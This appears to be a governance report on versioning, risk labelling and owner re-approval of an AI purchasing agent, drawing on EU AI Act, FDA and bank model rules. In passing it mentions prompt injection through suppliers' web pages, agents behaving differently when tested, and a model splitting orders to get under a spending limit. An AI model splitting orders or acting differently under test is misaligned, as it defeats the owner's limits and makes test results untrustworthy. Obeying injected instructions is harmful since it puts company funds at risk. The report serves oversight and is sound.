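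The main argument for labelling compatibility and risk separately is that software acts on the version number. Dependents' systems can automatically accept any update within the same major version, as Firetruck does with Ladder in the semantic versioning specification. If the company raises the order limit in version 1.1.0, those systems will take the update without asking anyone. That is correct for compatibility, but approvers need a separate signal. If the company also used major numbers for risk, every increase in the limit would block dependents' automatic updates for no technical reason.

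A developer choosing between Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 can see from the shared version number that they are the same generation of model. But the number leaves out the safeguards, which someone deciding whether staff may use Mythos needs to know about.

Some services already report several versions separately. EDITED's *Versioning & breaking changes* describes a hosted MCP server that sends each client the server's software version, the version of its contract with callers, and a fingerprint of its full set of tools. Customers can't pin the server to one build, but they can log all three values and notice when the fingerprint changes.

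However, people can get each additional label wrong. *MCP Server Versioning and Backwards Compatibility* describes the confusion when one server reported version 1.0.0 while its package listed 0.6.25. For reasons like this, the MCP registry advises publishers to give the server the same version number as the package or API behind it. API Evangelist recommends separate numbers because someone can rewrite the tool descriptions without changing the API. Both recommendations are reasonable. Numbers that look alike but measure different things are confusing, so the second label should be a word.

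A risk label also has problems that a version number doesn't. The team that wants to release the change will be tempted to call it low-risk. Risk also depends on which version the change is compared with, since 1.4.0 might differ little from 1.3.0 but a lot from the approved baseline. The label should always name that version, such as "high, compared with 1.0.0".

The simpler alternative is to keep one version number and declare the limits and safeguards part of the interface, so that raising the order limit counts as a major change. This is enough for a small company where the few people who depend on the agent or approve its changes all know each other, or for an agent that only drafts text for a person to check. An agent that can spend £50,000 at a time justifies the extra work of a second label.

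### A procedure for choosing both labels

The team can use the version number for compatibility and one of three words for risk.

- **High** means that the agent can do, spend or remember more than it could at the approved baseline, that it reads text from a new outside source, or that someone has removed, weakened or replaced a safeguard.
- **Medium** means that none of this applies, but the agent can read new internal data, the change affects every decision (as a new model or a lower reasoning effort does), or the tests are undecided.
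- **Low** covers the rest.

For each release, the team then works through these steps:

1. Compare the new manifest with the last release and with the approved baseline. Any difference requires a new version number, even a corrected comma.
2. Go through the mandate record line by line and ask whether the agent has gained a power or lost a safeguard. If it has, the risk is high, and good test results can't lower it.
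3. Ask whether any dependent would have to change something. If so, the release is MAJOR. Asking the dependents themselves is better than guessing, because they may rely on behaviour that nobody declared.
4. Test the whole combination of changes together. If the verdict is "worse", repair the agent. If the owner decides to accept the fall, the release is MAJOR and high-risk.
5. If the release isn't MAJOR, call it a PATCH only if it restores behaviour that the company has already documented and the verdict is "not worse". Everything else is MINOR, including a new model.
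6. If several people have contributed changes, use the highest number and the highest risk that any of them needs.

The table shows the result for the same ten changes, each made alone to version 1.0.0 and each with the verdict "not worse".

| Change | New version | Risk compared with 1.0.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling fix | 1.0.1 | Low |
| Reworded instruction | 1.1.0 | Low; medium if the instruction supports a safeguard |
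| Reply-length limit | 1.1.0 | Low |
| Renamed order field | 2.0.0 | Low, once the limit check reads the new field |
| New read-only tool | 1.1.0 | Medium; high if it reads text written by outsiders |
| Higher order limit | 1.1.0 | High |
| New model snapshot | 1.1.0 | High while only the model prevents split orders; otherwise medium |
| Lower reasoning effort | 1.1.0 | Medium |
| Memory switched on | 1.1.0 | High |
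| Security fix | 1.0.1 | Low |

Some of these classifications are matters of judgement. A team could reasonably class the reworded instruction as a patch if it only makes an existing rule clearer, as A2A Registry would. The read-only tool is high-risk when it reads outside text because that text may contain hidden instructions. If it reads suppliers' web pages, for example, any supplier could use its pages to give the agent instructions.

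The procedure depends heavily on the mandate record. If the record leaves out a safeguard, such as the register check, a team working through step 2 may not notice when an update removes it. Several updates correctly labelled low-risk can also together change the agent more than the owner would accept, so comparing each release only with the one before is not enough.

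## Deciding who must approve a changed agent again

After the company tests and labels version 1.1.0 of its purchasing agent, it must decide whether the budget holder's approval of version 1.0.0 covers the new version. If it doesn't, the budget holder must decide again whether the agent may keep its role and powers. This second decision is called a re-approval.

One reason to ask for re-approval is that the original approval relied on tests of version 1.0.0, and each change makes those results a weaker guide to what the agent will do. There would be a second reason even if testing were perfect, because the budget holder let the agent spend money subject to certain conditions, such as the check of the supplier register, and an update can remove a condition without worsening any test result.

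Wee takes her title from the ship of Theseus, whose old timbers the Athenians replaced until philosophers disagreed about whether it was still the same ship. An agent can likewise keep the same account and powers while the company replaces everything behind them. Wee asks whether the agent's authority still rests on a decision the business actually made, rather than whether it is still the same agent.

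The American law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, offers a useful comparison. Under it, an agent's authority can end without anyone revoking it if circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the person they act for would no longer agree. The legal scholar Deborah DeMott argues that an AI agent is an instrument, not an agent in this legal sense, so the rule doesn't apply to it directly. Someone at the company has to notice when an AI purchasing agent's authority has lapsed, because the agent can't be counted on to do so.

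### How an update removed the supplier check

In Wee's hypothetical example, the company wants to reduce delays, so an update replaces the live register check with the approval status that the company stored when it first took on each supplier. The update passes technical review. Months later, a supplier fails the company's background checks and the company removes it from the register. The agent reads the stored status, which is still "approved", and places a £40,000 order.

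The update could pass review because reviewers would compare the two versions' results on requests taken from ordinary work, which nearly always involve suppliers who are still approved. For those suppliers, the stored status matches the live register, so both versions place the same orders and the new one is faster. The bad order doesn't break the spending rules either, because £40,000 is below the £50,000 limit.

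The team could have caught the problem by removing a supplier from a test copy of the register after the agent had stored the supplier's status, then asking for an order. Version 1.0.0 would have refused, and the new version would have placed the order. But the team would only think of this test if it knew what the register check was for, and the engineer who wanted to reduce delays may have seen only a slow lookup. A written list of safeguards helps with testing as well as approval, because for each safeguard the team can write at least one test that fails when the safeguard is missing.

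The budget holder would instead have considered whether the agent may buy from a supplier that the company has since dropped. The answer is probably no, but the company could compromise by copying the register every night, so that a stored status is never more than about a day old, and keeping the live check for orders above £10,000. Whoever made the update put the budget holder's money at more risk to make the agent faster, probably without realising it.

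### The mandate record and its owner

A mandate record shows the people who release updates which conditions the approval depends on. The table gives an invented example that uses the entries Wee proposes and adds two more, a minimum pass rate and an end date.

| Entry | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Approved version | 1.0.0, with its release manifest |
| Purpose | Buying from approved suppliers |
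| Limit | £50,000 for each order, enforced by the harness |
| Safeguard in code | Live register check before each order, because the company may drop a supplier at any time |
| Safeguard that relies on the model | The agent doesn't split large purchases to get under the limit |
| Changes the owner allows in advance | Spelling corrections; security updates to the harness's packages |
| Lowest acceptable pass rate | 90% |
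| Owner | The budget holder |
| Approval ends | After 12 months, or when Anthropic retires the model |

Writing down the reason for each safeguard is useful. An engineer who reads that the company may drop a supplier at any time will see why a stored status is not good enough. The entry on split purchases is also useful because it shows that only the model's judgement prevents them.

Wee proposes that any change affecting a listed safeguard go to the owner for a mandate review before release, in addition to the engineers' usual release review. In the supplier example, the mandate review should have happened when the update removed the live check, months before the disputed order.

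The budget holder is a sensible owner for an agent's mandate because any loss would come out of that budget. Owners can't approve more than they may sign for themselves, so a request to let an agent spend £75,000 on an order has to go to someone more senior if the owner's limit is £60,000. If the owner leaves the company, someone has to take over the mandate, or the agent will be running without valid authority.

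Companies that follow ISO/IEC 42001:2023, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, can attach this step to its rules on planned changes in clauses 6.3 and 8.1, as Wee suggests. Clause 6.3 covers changes to the management system, meaning the company's rules and procedures for AI. Clause 8.1 covers day-to-day operation and requires the company to control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones, so it better fits a new prompt or model. Neither clause specifies which changes need the owner's approval. A company that already has a change form could add a question asking whether the change affects anything in the mandate record.

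### Ten small losses

Suppose the company accepts a drop of up to two points in the agent's pass rate, and each of the next ten releases lowers it by one point.

| Version | Pass rate | Fall from the previous release | Fall from 1.0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0.0 | 92% | | |
| 1.1.0 | 91% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 1.2.0 | 90% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 1.3.0 | 89% | 1 point | 3 points |
| … | … | … | … |
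| 1.10.0 | 82% | 1 point | 10 points |

If reviewers compare each version only with the one before, all ten versions pass. For an agent that handles 2,000 requests a year, the number it gets wrong then rises from 160 to 360 a year, although nobody decided to accept that increase. If reviewers compare each version with the approved baseline, they stop the third one.

The table doesn't account for chance, which makes comparing with the baseline even more important. By the formula for the number of runs, detecting a fall from 92% to 91% takes about 9,600 runs of each version, which few companies will pay for, while detecting a fall from 92% to 82% takes about 140. A team with a modest testing budget could therefore miss all ten steps and still easily detect the total fall.

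Changes that don't show up in the pass rate can also add up. A cheaper model, a lower reasoning effort and a shorter prompt might each look harmless, but together they could make the agent reason much less about each order than the version the owner approved.

Re-approval moves the baseline, so a careless owner can bring the same problem back. An owner who approves pass rates of 90%, then 88%, then 86% may never have considered the total drop. The mandate record above therefore includes a lowest acceptable pass rate, which the owner can still lower, but only openly.

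The baseline also cannot be rerun once the provider retires the model it uses, so the company should run the old and new versions on the same requests during the notice period and save the results. If the owner then approves the replacement, it can become the new baseline.

### A strict rule and a more lenient one

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes strict rules for banks and other financial institutions. Its system keeps an inventory of agents and runs only those with the status "validated". Any edit to a system prompt counts as a change of model, and the agent must go through a set of tests again. The system suspends an agent if its running prompt doesn't match the registered hash. It also suspends an agent at once if the provider changes the model, and reinstates it only after it passes the tests again. Agents in the two highest of three risk tiers can't get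 a waiver.

Their reason for the model rule is specific to their design. They monitor each agent by comparing its written reasoning with a baseline recorded during validation. A new model may phrase its reasoning differently, so comparing it with the old baseline could raise false alarms or miss real problems.

Wee is more lenient. She thinks the mandate can stay in force after a security patch, or after a switch to a new model that passes "the same evaluations" as the old one, and that checking every release against the mandate would be too much work. She wants the owner to look again when a change alters the basis of the original decision. Her examples are removing a supplier check, widening access to payments, changing the purchasing objective and handing purchasing decisions to another agent.

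The strict rule is expensive because even correcting a comma in the prompt would trigger a full re-approval. For an agent in the top tier, Narayanan and Nagaraj require at least 500 sample runs and a person to read at least a tenth of them. At $5 to $15 for a complex run, the range that Bhardwaj uses, the minimum 500 runs would cost $2,500 to $7,500. Staff will probably save up small corrections and release them together to avoid repeating the process, which makes it harder to trace a fault to one edit.

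The evidence for the strict rule is also thin. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their framework on 17 simulated agents, with artificial data in place of a real model's reasoning. The simulation showed that one failed agent blocked the six agents that depended on it directly or indirectly, and that the monitor detected large shifts the researchers had introduced. It wasn't designed to show how often a new prompt or model makes an approved agent unsafe.

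The suspension need not be very disruptive, because a company that pins its model can validate the replacement while the old version keeps working. A company would have to suspend the agent only if it relied on an alias, or if the provider retired the old model before the replacement was ready. Suspension is reasonable in both cases because the company would otherwise be running an untested model with a spending account.

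The lenient rule depends heavily on "the same evaluations". People write tests for the faults they expect, which are often faults they have seen in the old version. A more capable model might get around a rule in a way the old model never tried, such as splitting a £90,000 purchase in two, and the old tests might not cover it. Agents may also behave differently when being tested, as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns. If so, passing the same tests twice is weaker evidence than it seems.

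The disagreement is largely about what the original approval relied on. The lenient rule is good enough if code enforces every safeguard. But if only the model's judgement prevents split orders, the owner should decide whether to accept a new model. This follows from Wee's own rule, as long as the mandate record lists the model's judgement as a safeguard. Every prompt edit should lead to a new test, but it needs the owner's approval only if it affects something in the record.

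### What security agencies and the FCA recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate published its guidance on 1 May 2026 with five other cyber security agencies, from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance has no explicit rule on re-approval after a version change, but one of its scenarios is close to Wee's. An organisation lets an agent manage procurement approvals, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and inherits the agent's excessive access, which is enough to alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

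In a second scenario, a customer support agent keeps relying on stored permission decisions, so an attacker can use account functions that should need a new check for every request. The agencies call this a stale "allow" decision. The supplier status in Wee's example is stale in the same way, though because of an ordinary update rather than an attack.

Several of the Australian Signals Directorate's recommendations only work if the organisation has an approved version to compare with:

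- Before an agent acts, its operators should compare its current objectives with an approved baseline.
- Agents should use only tools and versions on an approved list, and staff should regularly verify that these are still secure.
- Operators should be able to return an agent to a version whose behaviour they know to be good.
- They should widen an agent's access in stages, and use continuous evaluation to decide when to widen it further or cut it back.

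The agencies also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that can spend £50,000 at a time without approval does not fit that description. A company that goes ahead anyway could start with a much lower limit and ask the owner to approve each increase.

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the publication contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements. It applies to the financial firms the FCA regulates, but most of the problems it describes could arise at any company.

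The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA found some firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI. Others deployed a tool first and set up governance later, so they had no clear way to escalate problems when they emerged. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) adds that some firms didn't adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. It also reports the FCA's view that agents need "continuous, conditional assurance", which probably means an approval should last only while its conditions hold.

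Many companies buy agents from vendors, who may change them after approval. Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) warns that a vendor may swap in a new model, widen the agent's access to customer information or switch on features that nobody reviewed, and that existing contracts may not require adequate notice. Without notice, the owner can't review a change until its effects appear. The article advises companies to reassess material changes and keep the vendor's notices and their own decisions. The FCA recommends that firms consider negotiating a right to notice of model changes, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

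The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, plans further rules for agents in a framework with standards for their identity, delegated authority and accountability. In November it published a page, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), setting out its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

### Approval by habit

An owner who receives 40 approval requests a year, 38 of them trivial, will soon start signing them unread. The FCA has seen something similar. *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, warns that human oversight can become a box-ticking exercise and that heavy reliance on manual review can give a false sense of comfort.

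The best remedy is to send the owner fewer requests. The owner can authorise certain kinds of change in advance, and the team can then release them without asking again. Wee includes these changes in the mandate record and notes that Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act treats some changes documented in advance similarly.

A good entry of this kind names the component, the type of change and the condition, such as "security updates to the harness's packages, if every safeguard test passes and the pass rate is not worse than that of 1.0.0". "Improvements to the prompt" is too vague, because it could cover almost anything, including an instruction to complete every request without unnecessary questions. The owner might also authorise new models from the same provider in advance, but only once a check in code blocks split orders.

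The remaining requests should contain a question the owner can answer, such as "The agent would check suppliers once a day instead of before every order, and could buy from a supplier dropped that morning. Do you accept this?" This is much harder to sign without thinking than a request worded "Approve release 1.4.0?"

### Urgent fixes

Re-approval takes time, during which an attacker may be exploiting a flaw. If the agent reaches its users through an app platform, the platform's own review can add to the delay. OpenAI released a quick edit to GPT-4o's system prompt before the full rollback. If the edit had needed a complete round of validation first, users would have had the unrepaired model for longer.

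Companies can handle urgent fixes with an emergency release, in which two people approve the fix, the team deploys it at once, and the owner reviews it within a fixed time, say five working days. If the owner hasn't approved it by then, the team withdraws the fix or reduces the agent's powers until it can build a better fix. Without a deadline, the owner is likely to forget the review, and people will start to use the emergency route for ordinary changes that are running late.

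An emergency release should never give the agent new powers. It may repair a flaw or tighten a safeguard, but a higher spending limit should wait for the owner's approval. The company can pause the agent or cut its limit without asking the owner first, because the agent then has less authority than the owner approved. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends similar protections, including rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Reductions still carry some risk. For example, a new address filter might block valid orders, but people usually notice a missing delivery soon and can undo the change.

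### Cost

Testing is the most expensive part of a review, and the team has to do it before any sensible release, whether or not the owner is involved. Re-approval mostly adds the owner's time. An agent that places 2,000 orders a year at an average of £5,000 spends £10 million, and keeping track of that is worth a few hours of the budget holder's attention. The same procedure would be wasteful for an agent that only drafts emails for a person to send.

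A company can further reduce the work of re-approval by giving each approval an end date. The team can then release minor updates without the owner's approval, and the owner will see their combined effect at the next renewal. A year is reasonable for the purchasing agent, since the provider will probably retire its model in about that time and the company will have to test a replacement anyway.

End dates on approvals also prompt a review of changes that nobody released. In the year after approval, the provider may have updated its serving software, the agent's memory may have filled with notes, and other agents may have started to rely on its orders. The procurement agent in the security agencies' scenario had this kind of history, and nobody reviewed its permissions after the first day.

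The end date needs a consequence, or people will ignore it. Switching the agent off overnight could leave a warehouse without supplies, so it would be better for the agent to lose permission to place orders and instead draft them for staff to approve. The company should warn the owner a month ahead. Owners can also start renewing out of habit, so they should see the full list of differences from the approved baseline, along with any orders that went wrong.

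### Changes mislabelled as patches

If a patch goes out in an hour and a high-risk change takes two weeks, the person making a change has a strong reason to call it a patch. They may honestly believe it is one. The engineer who replaced the live supplier check, for example, may have seen the change as a speed improvement.

Someone other than a change's author should choose its risk label. Narayanan and Nagaraj apply the same principle to an agent's impact score, which the head of the business line assigns and the chief risk officer, or a delegate, countersigns. According to Mondaq, the FCA expects compliance, risk and audit staff to have enough expertise to challenge the use of AI and enough authority to intervene. A reviewer who can't follow the change will accept the author's description of it.

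Software can do part of this work by comparing two release manifests and marking a release as high-risk if the permissions have changed or if anyone has edited the code that enforces the spending limit or the register check. The release's author would then have to persuade a reviewer to lower the risk label. The agent should have no part in the decision, even if it can rewrite its own skills. The Australian Signals Directorate wants system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval, and the same reasoning applies to changes to the agent.

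A small company may have nobody independent enough to check every risk label, but it can check some of them afterwards. Suppose a fifth of the releases labelled low-risk should have been labelled higher-risk. If a colleague rechecks ten of them at random, the colleague has an 89% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

### Telling the suppliers

Suppliers won't automatically know when an owner refuses re-approval or lowers the agent's limit. They still receive orders from the same account through the same channel. Wee explains that under both American and English law, a business can remain bound by what it has led others to believe about an agent's authority. The English Court of Appeal reasoned in 2005 that a business can't use a change it hasn't communicated to withdraw an impression it has already given. The agent in that case was not an AI system, so it is less certain how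 courts would treat an AI agent's orders.

In the supplier example, the company might therefore have to pay for the £40,000 order even though it had removed the supplier from its register. The supplier's claim would be weak if it knew about the removal and knew that the company bought only from registered suppliers. Wee recommends that companies agree with key suppliers on who is responsible for automated orders, and on how and when to give notice of a reduced mandate. The team that lowers an agent's limit should send these notices the same day.

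### Approval routes for the purchasing agent

The table brings these rules together with the risk labels. The time limits are suggestions that each company should adjust.

| Class of change | Example | Who approves | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, allowed in advance | Spelling fix; security update to a package | The owner already has; a reviewer confirms that the change fits the list | Before release |
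| Low risk, other | Limit on the length of replies | A reviewer who didn't write the change | Before release |
| Medium risk | Tool that reads internal price history; new model when code enforces every safeguard | The reviewer; the owner has five working days to object | Before release |
| High risk | Removed supplier check; memory switched on; new model when only its judgement prevents split orders | The owner, plus security staff if the agent reads text from outsiders | Before release |
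| Beyond the owner's own authority | £75,000 limit when the owner may sign for £60,000 | A more senior budget holder | Before release |
| Emergency fix | Repair of a flaw that attackers are using | Two people on duty, then the owner | Release at once; owner's review within five working days |
| Reduction of powers | Lower limit; paused agent | Anyone on duty | At once; owner and suppliers told the same day |
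| Unannounced change by a provider or vendor | An alias moves to a new model | The owner, after a full test | The agent only drafts orders until then |
| End of the approval | Twelve months have passed, or the model is retiring | The owner, for the whole agent as a new baseline | Before the end date |

A release that combines several changes takes the slowest approval route that any of them needs, so a spelling fix packaged with a higher order limit has to wait for the owner's approval. If the spelling fix is urgent, the team can release it separately.

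## Laws and company policies that say when a change needs fresh approval

Companies write the approval routes in the table above for themselves. Regulators have dealt with the same problem for longer, because medical devices and banks' risk models also need permission before use and keep changing afterwards. AI developers have written their own rules about when an updated model needs new safety tests. Few of these rules bind a company with a purchasing agent, but some have been in use long enough to show which ways of classifying changes work.

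### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which are used in listed fields such as recruitment or education, or as safety parts of regulated products. The provider of such a system (roughly, the company that develops it and sells or uses it under its own name) must carry out a conformity assessment before releasing it. This is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements for risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, among others.

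Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Article 43(4), which myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces, requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the provider never sells the modified system to anyone else and the current user keeps using it.

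For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the new assessment alone, as the European Commission's *Article 43* explains. An outside body is involved mainly for biometric systems whose provider has not fully applied the official standards, and for products that already need outside inspection. A recruitment agent therefore gets fresh approval when its provider checks the system again and signs a new declaration.

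Under Recital 128, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, a high-risk system counts as new and needs a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" its compliance. The recital's examples are a new operating system and a new software architecture. A provider can't wait to see whether results get worse. The Act doesn't specify whether a new language model counts, but a new model usually changes an agent's behaviour much more than a new operating system does. The provider of a high-risk agent should probably assume that an unplanned model swap requires a new assessment.

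Article 43(4) makes an exception for planned changes to systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system isn't a substantial modification if the provider settled it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The recital explains learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions. An agent that saves notes and acts on them later arguably does this. Installing a new model doesn't count as this kind of learning, because people make that change.

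However, the definition in Article 3(23) excludes any change that the provider planned in the first assessment, and it doesn't mention learning. On that reading, a provider could plan a model replacement too. The two provisions are hard to reconcile, so a cautious provider would write down the planned change and the tests that the new version has to pass.

Suppose a firm sells an agent that shortlists job applicants. The firm states in its documentation that the agent will adjust how it weighs skills based on employers' feedback, within set limits, and that the firm will check for bias each month. An adjustment within those limits needs no new assessment. If the firm then offers the agent for deciding which employees to dismiss, the purpose has changed and the firm has to assess it again. An employer that made the same change on its own would take on the provider's duties under Article 25.

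These rules don't apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it, partly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amending law is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the Slovenian regulator. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

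- 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields, such as employment, education and access to essential services.
- 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products.

The preamble to the amending law mentions corrections to Article 43(3) but none to 43(4), so the duty to reassess appears to be unchanged.

Version changes will also determine when the law starts to apply to older systems. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market at the start date is exempt from most of the rules until its design changes significantly. According to Recital 177, this means much the same as a substantial modification. The provider of a shortlisting agent released in mid-2027 would therefore have a reason to avoid big updates, since one could trigger the full set of duties. But if the agent runs on a hosted model, replacing that model when it is retired could also end the exemption.

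Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model legally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which a company trains a model a little further on its own examples, uses far less.

### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices, including diagnostic software, may be sold in the United States. If a manufacturer later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it normally has to apply again. For software that improves with retraining, this could mean an application every few months. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer instead asks once, usually in its original application, for permission to make specific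 changes later.

The current FDA guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* describes the plan as having three parts.

- The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. They should be few and specific enough to test, and the device has to keep its intended use.
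- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make each change, including the data it will collect, how it will retrain the model, the test results that the new version has to reach, and how it will deliver the update and tell users.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes affect each other and what they do together.

The last of these would have helped with OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which combined adjustments that had each looked fine alone.

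Mondaq's law firm article *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains that a manufacturer can release changes covered by an authorised plan without a new application for each one. This applies to all three of the FDA's main routes to market. Changes outside the plan can still require a new application.

A 2019 FDA discussion paper illustrates when a change needs a new review. Software in an intensive care unit reads a patient's heart trace, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects that the patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more real ones. If the retrained version meets the targets, the manufacturer can release it under the plan. But if the new version can also predict instability 15 minutes in advance, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this, that is outside the plan.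 It needs a new review, even though the software has only got better, because doctors would use a prediction differently from an alarm.

If a retrained version misses a target that the manufacturer set in its plan, the manufacturer can't release it under that plan, and lowering the target afterwards would generally require another submission. A manufacturer that ignores the protocol is selling a device the FDA hasn't authorised. The plan is stricter than the list of changes that a budget holder might authorise in advance, because the people who want to release the update can't change the conditions on their own.

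An agent built on someone else's model would fit the scheme poorly. The manufacturer can't specify a move to the provider's next model in advance, because that model may not exist yet. It could specify the tests, but those would cover only the faults it could foresee. A plan is easier to write for a retrained alarm, which has one job and two main ways of failing, than for an agent that can use a dozen tools.

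### Credit-risk models at EU banks

Banks have to fund part of their lending with their own capital, and riskier loans require more of it. The minimum is 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, which are the total of its loans and other holdings after scaling each one by its riskiness. With permission, a bank can use its own model to estimate the riskiness of its loans, which gives it an incentive to use a model that produces low estimates.

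The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) therefore sorts changes to these models into three classes.

| Class | When it applies | What the bank has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Material | The change lowers the bank's total risk-weighted assets for credit by 1.5% or more, or those covered by the model by 15% or more, or it is on a list of major design changes | Get the supervisor's permission first |
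| Prior notice | The change lowers the risk-weighted assets covered by the model by at least 5%, or it is on a second list | Tell the supervisor at least two months before |
| Later notice | Everything else | Tell the supervisor afterwards, at least once a year |

The two percentages for material changes catch different cases. Here are four invented changes at a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets for credit, none of them on either list:

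| The model covers | The change lowers this by | Share of the model's total | Share of the bank's total | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10bn | €0.4bn | 4% | 0.4% | Later notice |
| €10bn | €1.2bn | 12% | 1.2% | Prior notice |
| €5bn | €0.8bn | 16% | 0.8% | Material |
| €40bn | €1.6bn | 4% | 1.6% | Material |

The last change barely alters the model's results in percentage terms, but it would let the bank hold €128 million less capital (8% of €1.6 billion). The test measures both how much the model has changed and how much the change matters to the bank's safety.

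Only decreases count towards these thresholds. A change that makes the bank hold more capital can still be on one of the lists, but it won't be material because of its size, however large the increase. The purchasing agent's risk label works in a similar way, since extra powers raise the risk and a lower spending limit doesn't.

Two of the regulation's rules would suit almost any company. A bank may not split one material change into several smaller ones, and when in doubt it must choose the highest class that might apply. Suppose a model covers €10 billion of assets and the bank cuts that by €1.8 billion in three equal steps. Each 6% cut alone would need only prior notice, but the regulation treats them as one 18% change that needs permission.

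The rule against splitting doesn't prevent gradual drift, because the regulation compares results before and after each change rather than comparing them with the version the supervisor last approved. If a bank made ten unrelated changes over several years, each lowering the model's total by 4%, none would cross a threshold, but the total would end up about a third lower (1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 34%). The supervisor would hear about each change within a year and could intervene at any time, but someone would have to work out the combined effect. Comparing every version with an approved baseline does this automatically.

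The bank also has to apply for new permission if it doesn't start using the new model on the date given in the original permission. The application must include the reason for the change, the results of an independent review, and the model's current and previous version numbers.

Changes to market-risk models, which estimate possible losses from trading, fall into two classes rather than the three used for some other bank models. They need either approval or four weeks' notice, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation on RTS specifying the conditions for assessing the materiality* (2025).

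### A decade of approvals

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts these technical rules, reviewed the credit-risk classes after ten years of use. Its *Final Report on RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes* (2026) concludes that too many changes counted as material. Handling banks' requests left supervisors less time to investigate problems they had found themselves, and banks waited a long time to put improvements into use.

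The EBA's proposed amendment keeps the 1.5%, 15% and 5% thresholds for model changes but shortens the list of changes that always need permission. Complete redesigns, such as replacing a simple formula with a neural network, stay on the list because the new model would be harder for people to interpret and challenge. Adding a factor to the model or improving its data quality would need permission only if the change crossed a threshold or substantially reshuffled borrowers' ratings. The draft takes effect only after the European Commission endorses and publishes it.

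Several details of the draft are useful for agents too:

- Modifications of the same kind count as one change even if the bank makes them at different times. So do different modifications made together. A bank can split a change that takes more than a year to introduce, but only under a plan it has sent to the supervisor.
- Updating the list of loans that the approved model scores is not a change to the model. The purchasing agent's supplier register is similar, because its contents are meant to change from day to day.
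- If the bank makes its own tests of the model more lenient, for example by dropping a test or lowering a pass mark, it has to give notice first. If it makes them stricter, it can report this afterwards.
- Using an approved model for new kinds of loan needs permission unless the bank can show that the model suits them. It always needs permission if the new loans' risk-weighted assets are 15% or more of what the model already covers.

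The rule on tests covers a gap in many companies' procedures. A team might review every prompt edit, then lower the pass mark in its test software without telling anyone. The next version would pass, and the records would look normal.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, carried out 74 on-site investigations of banks' models in 2025. More than 90% of them began because a bank had asked for approval of a new model or a material change. The ECB (2026) announced that from 1 October 2026, banks will be allowed to start using a changed credit-risk model shortly after submitting a complete application, if their internal control staff have confirmed that it follows the rules.

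A bank's risk weights may not fall below 98% of their current level until the ECB has investigated the new model on site. If a group of loans has an average risk weight of 50% and the new model puts it at 40%, the bank has to use 49% in the meantime. When a bank extends a model to new loans, the floor is 100% of the current weights. In sensitive cases, the ECB can make the bank wait for the investigation before using the model.

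A company could do the same with its purchasing agent. If Anthropic is about to retire the old model, the company can release a tested replacement at once with a £5,000 limit per order, then restore the £50,000 limit after the budget holder has reviewed a few weeks of orders. The agent keeps working, and a delay in the review is somewhat inconvenient but adds little risk.

The bank reforms are the best available evidence in the dispute between strict and lenient re-approval, although they involve statistical models, which are much more predictable than agents. The earlier rule sent many changes to the supervisor, which took up time that staff needed to look for real problems. The reforms relaxed that rule but kept the numerical thresholds and a short list of changes that always need permission. They also limited what a bank could gain before the review was finished.

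### American guidance leaves out agents

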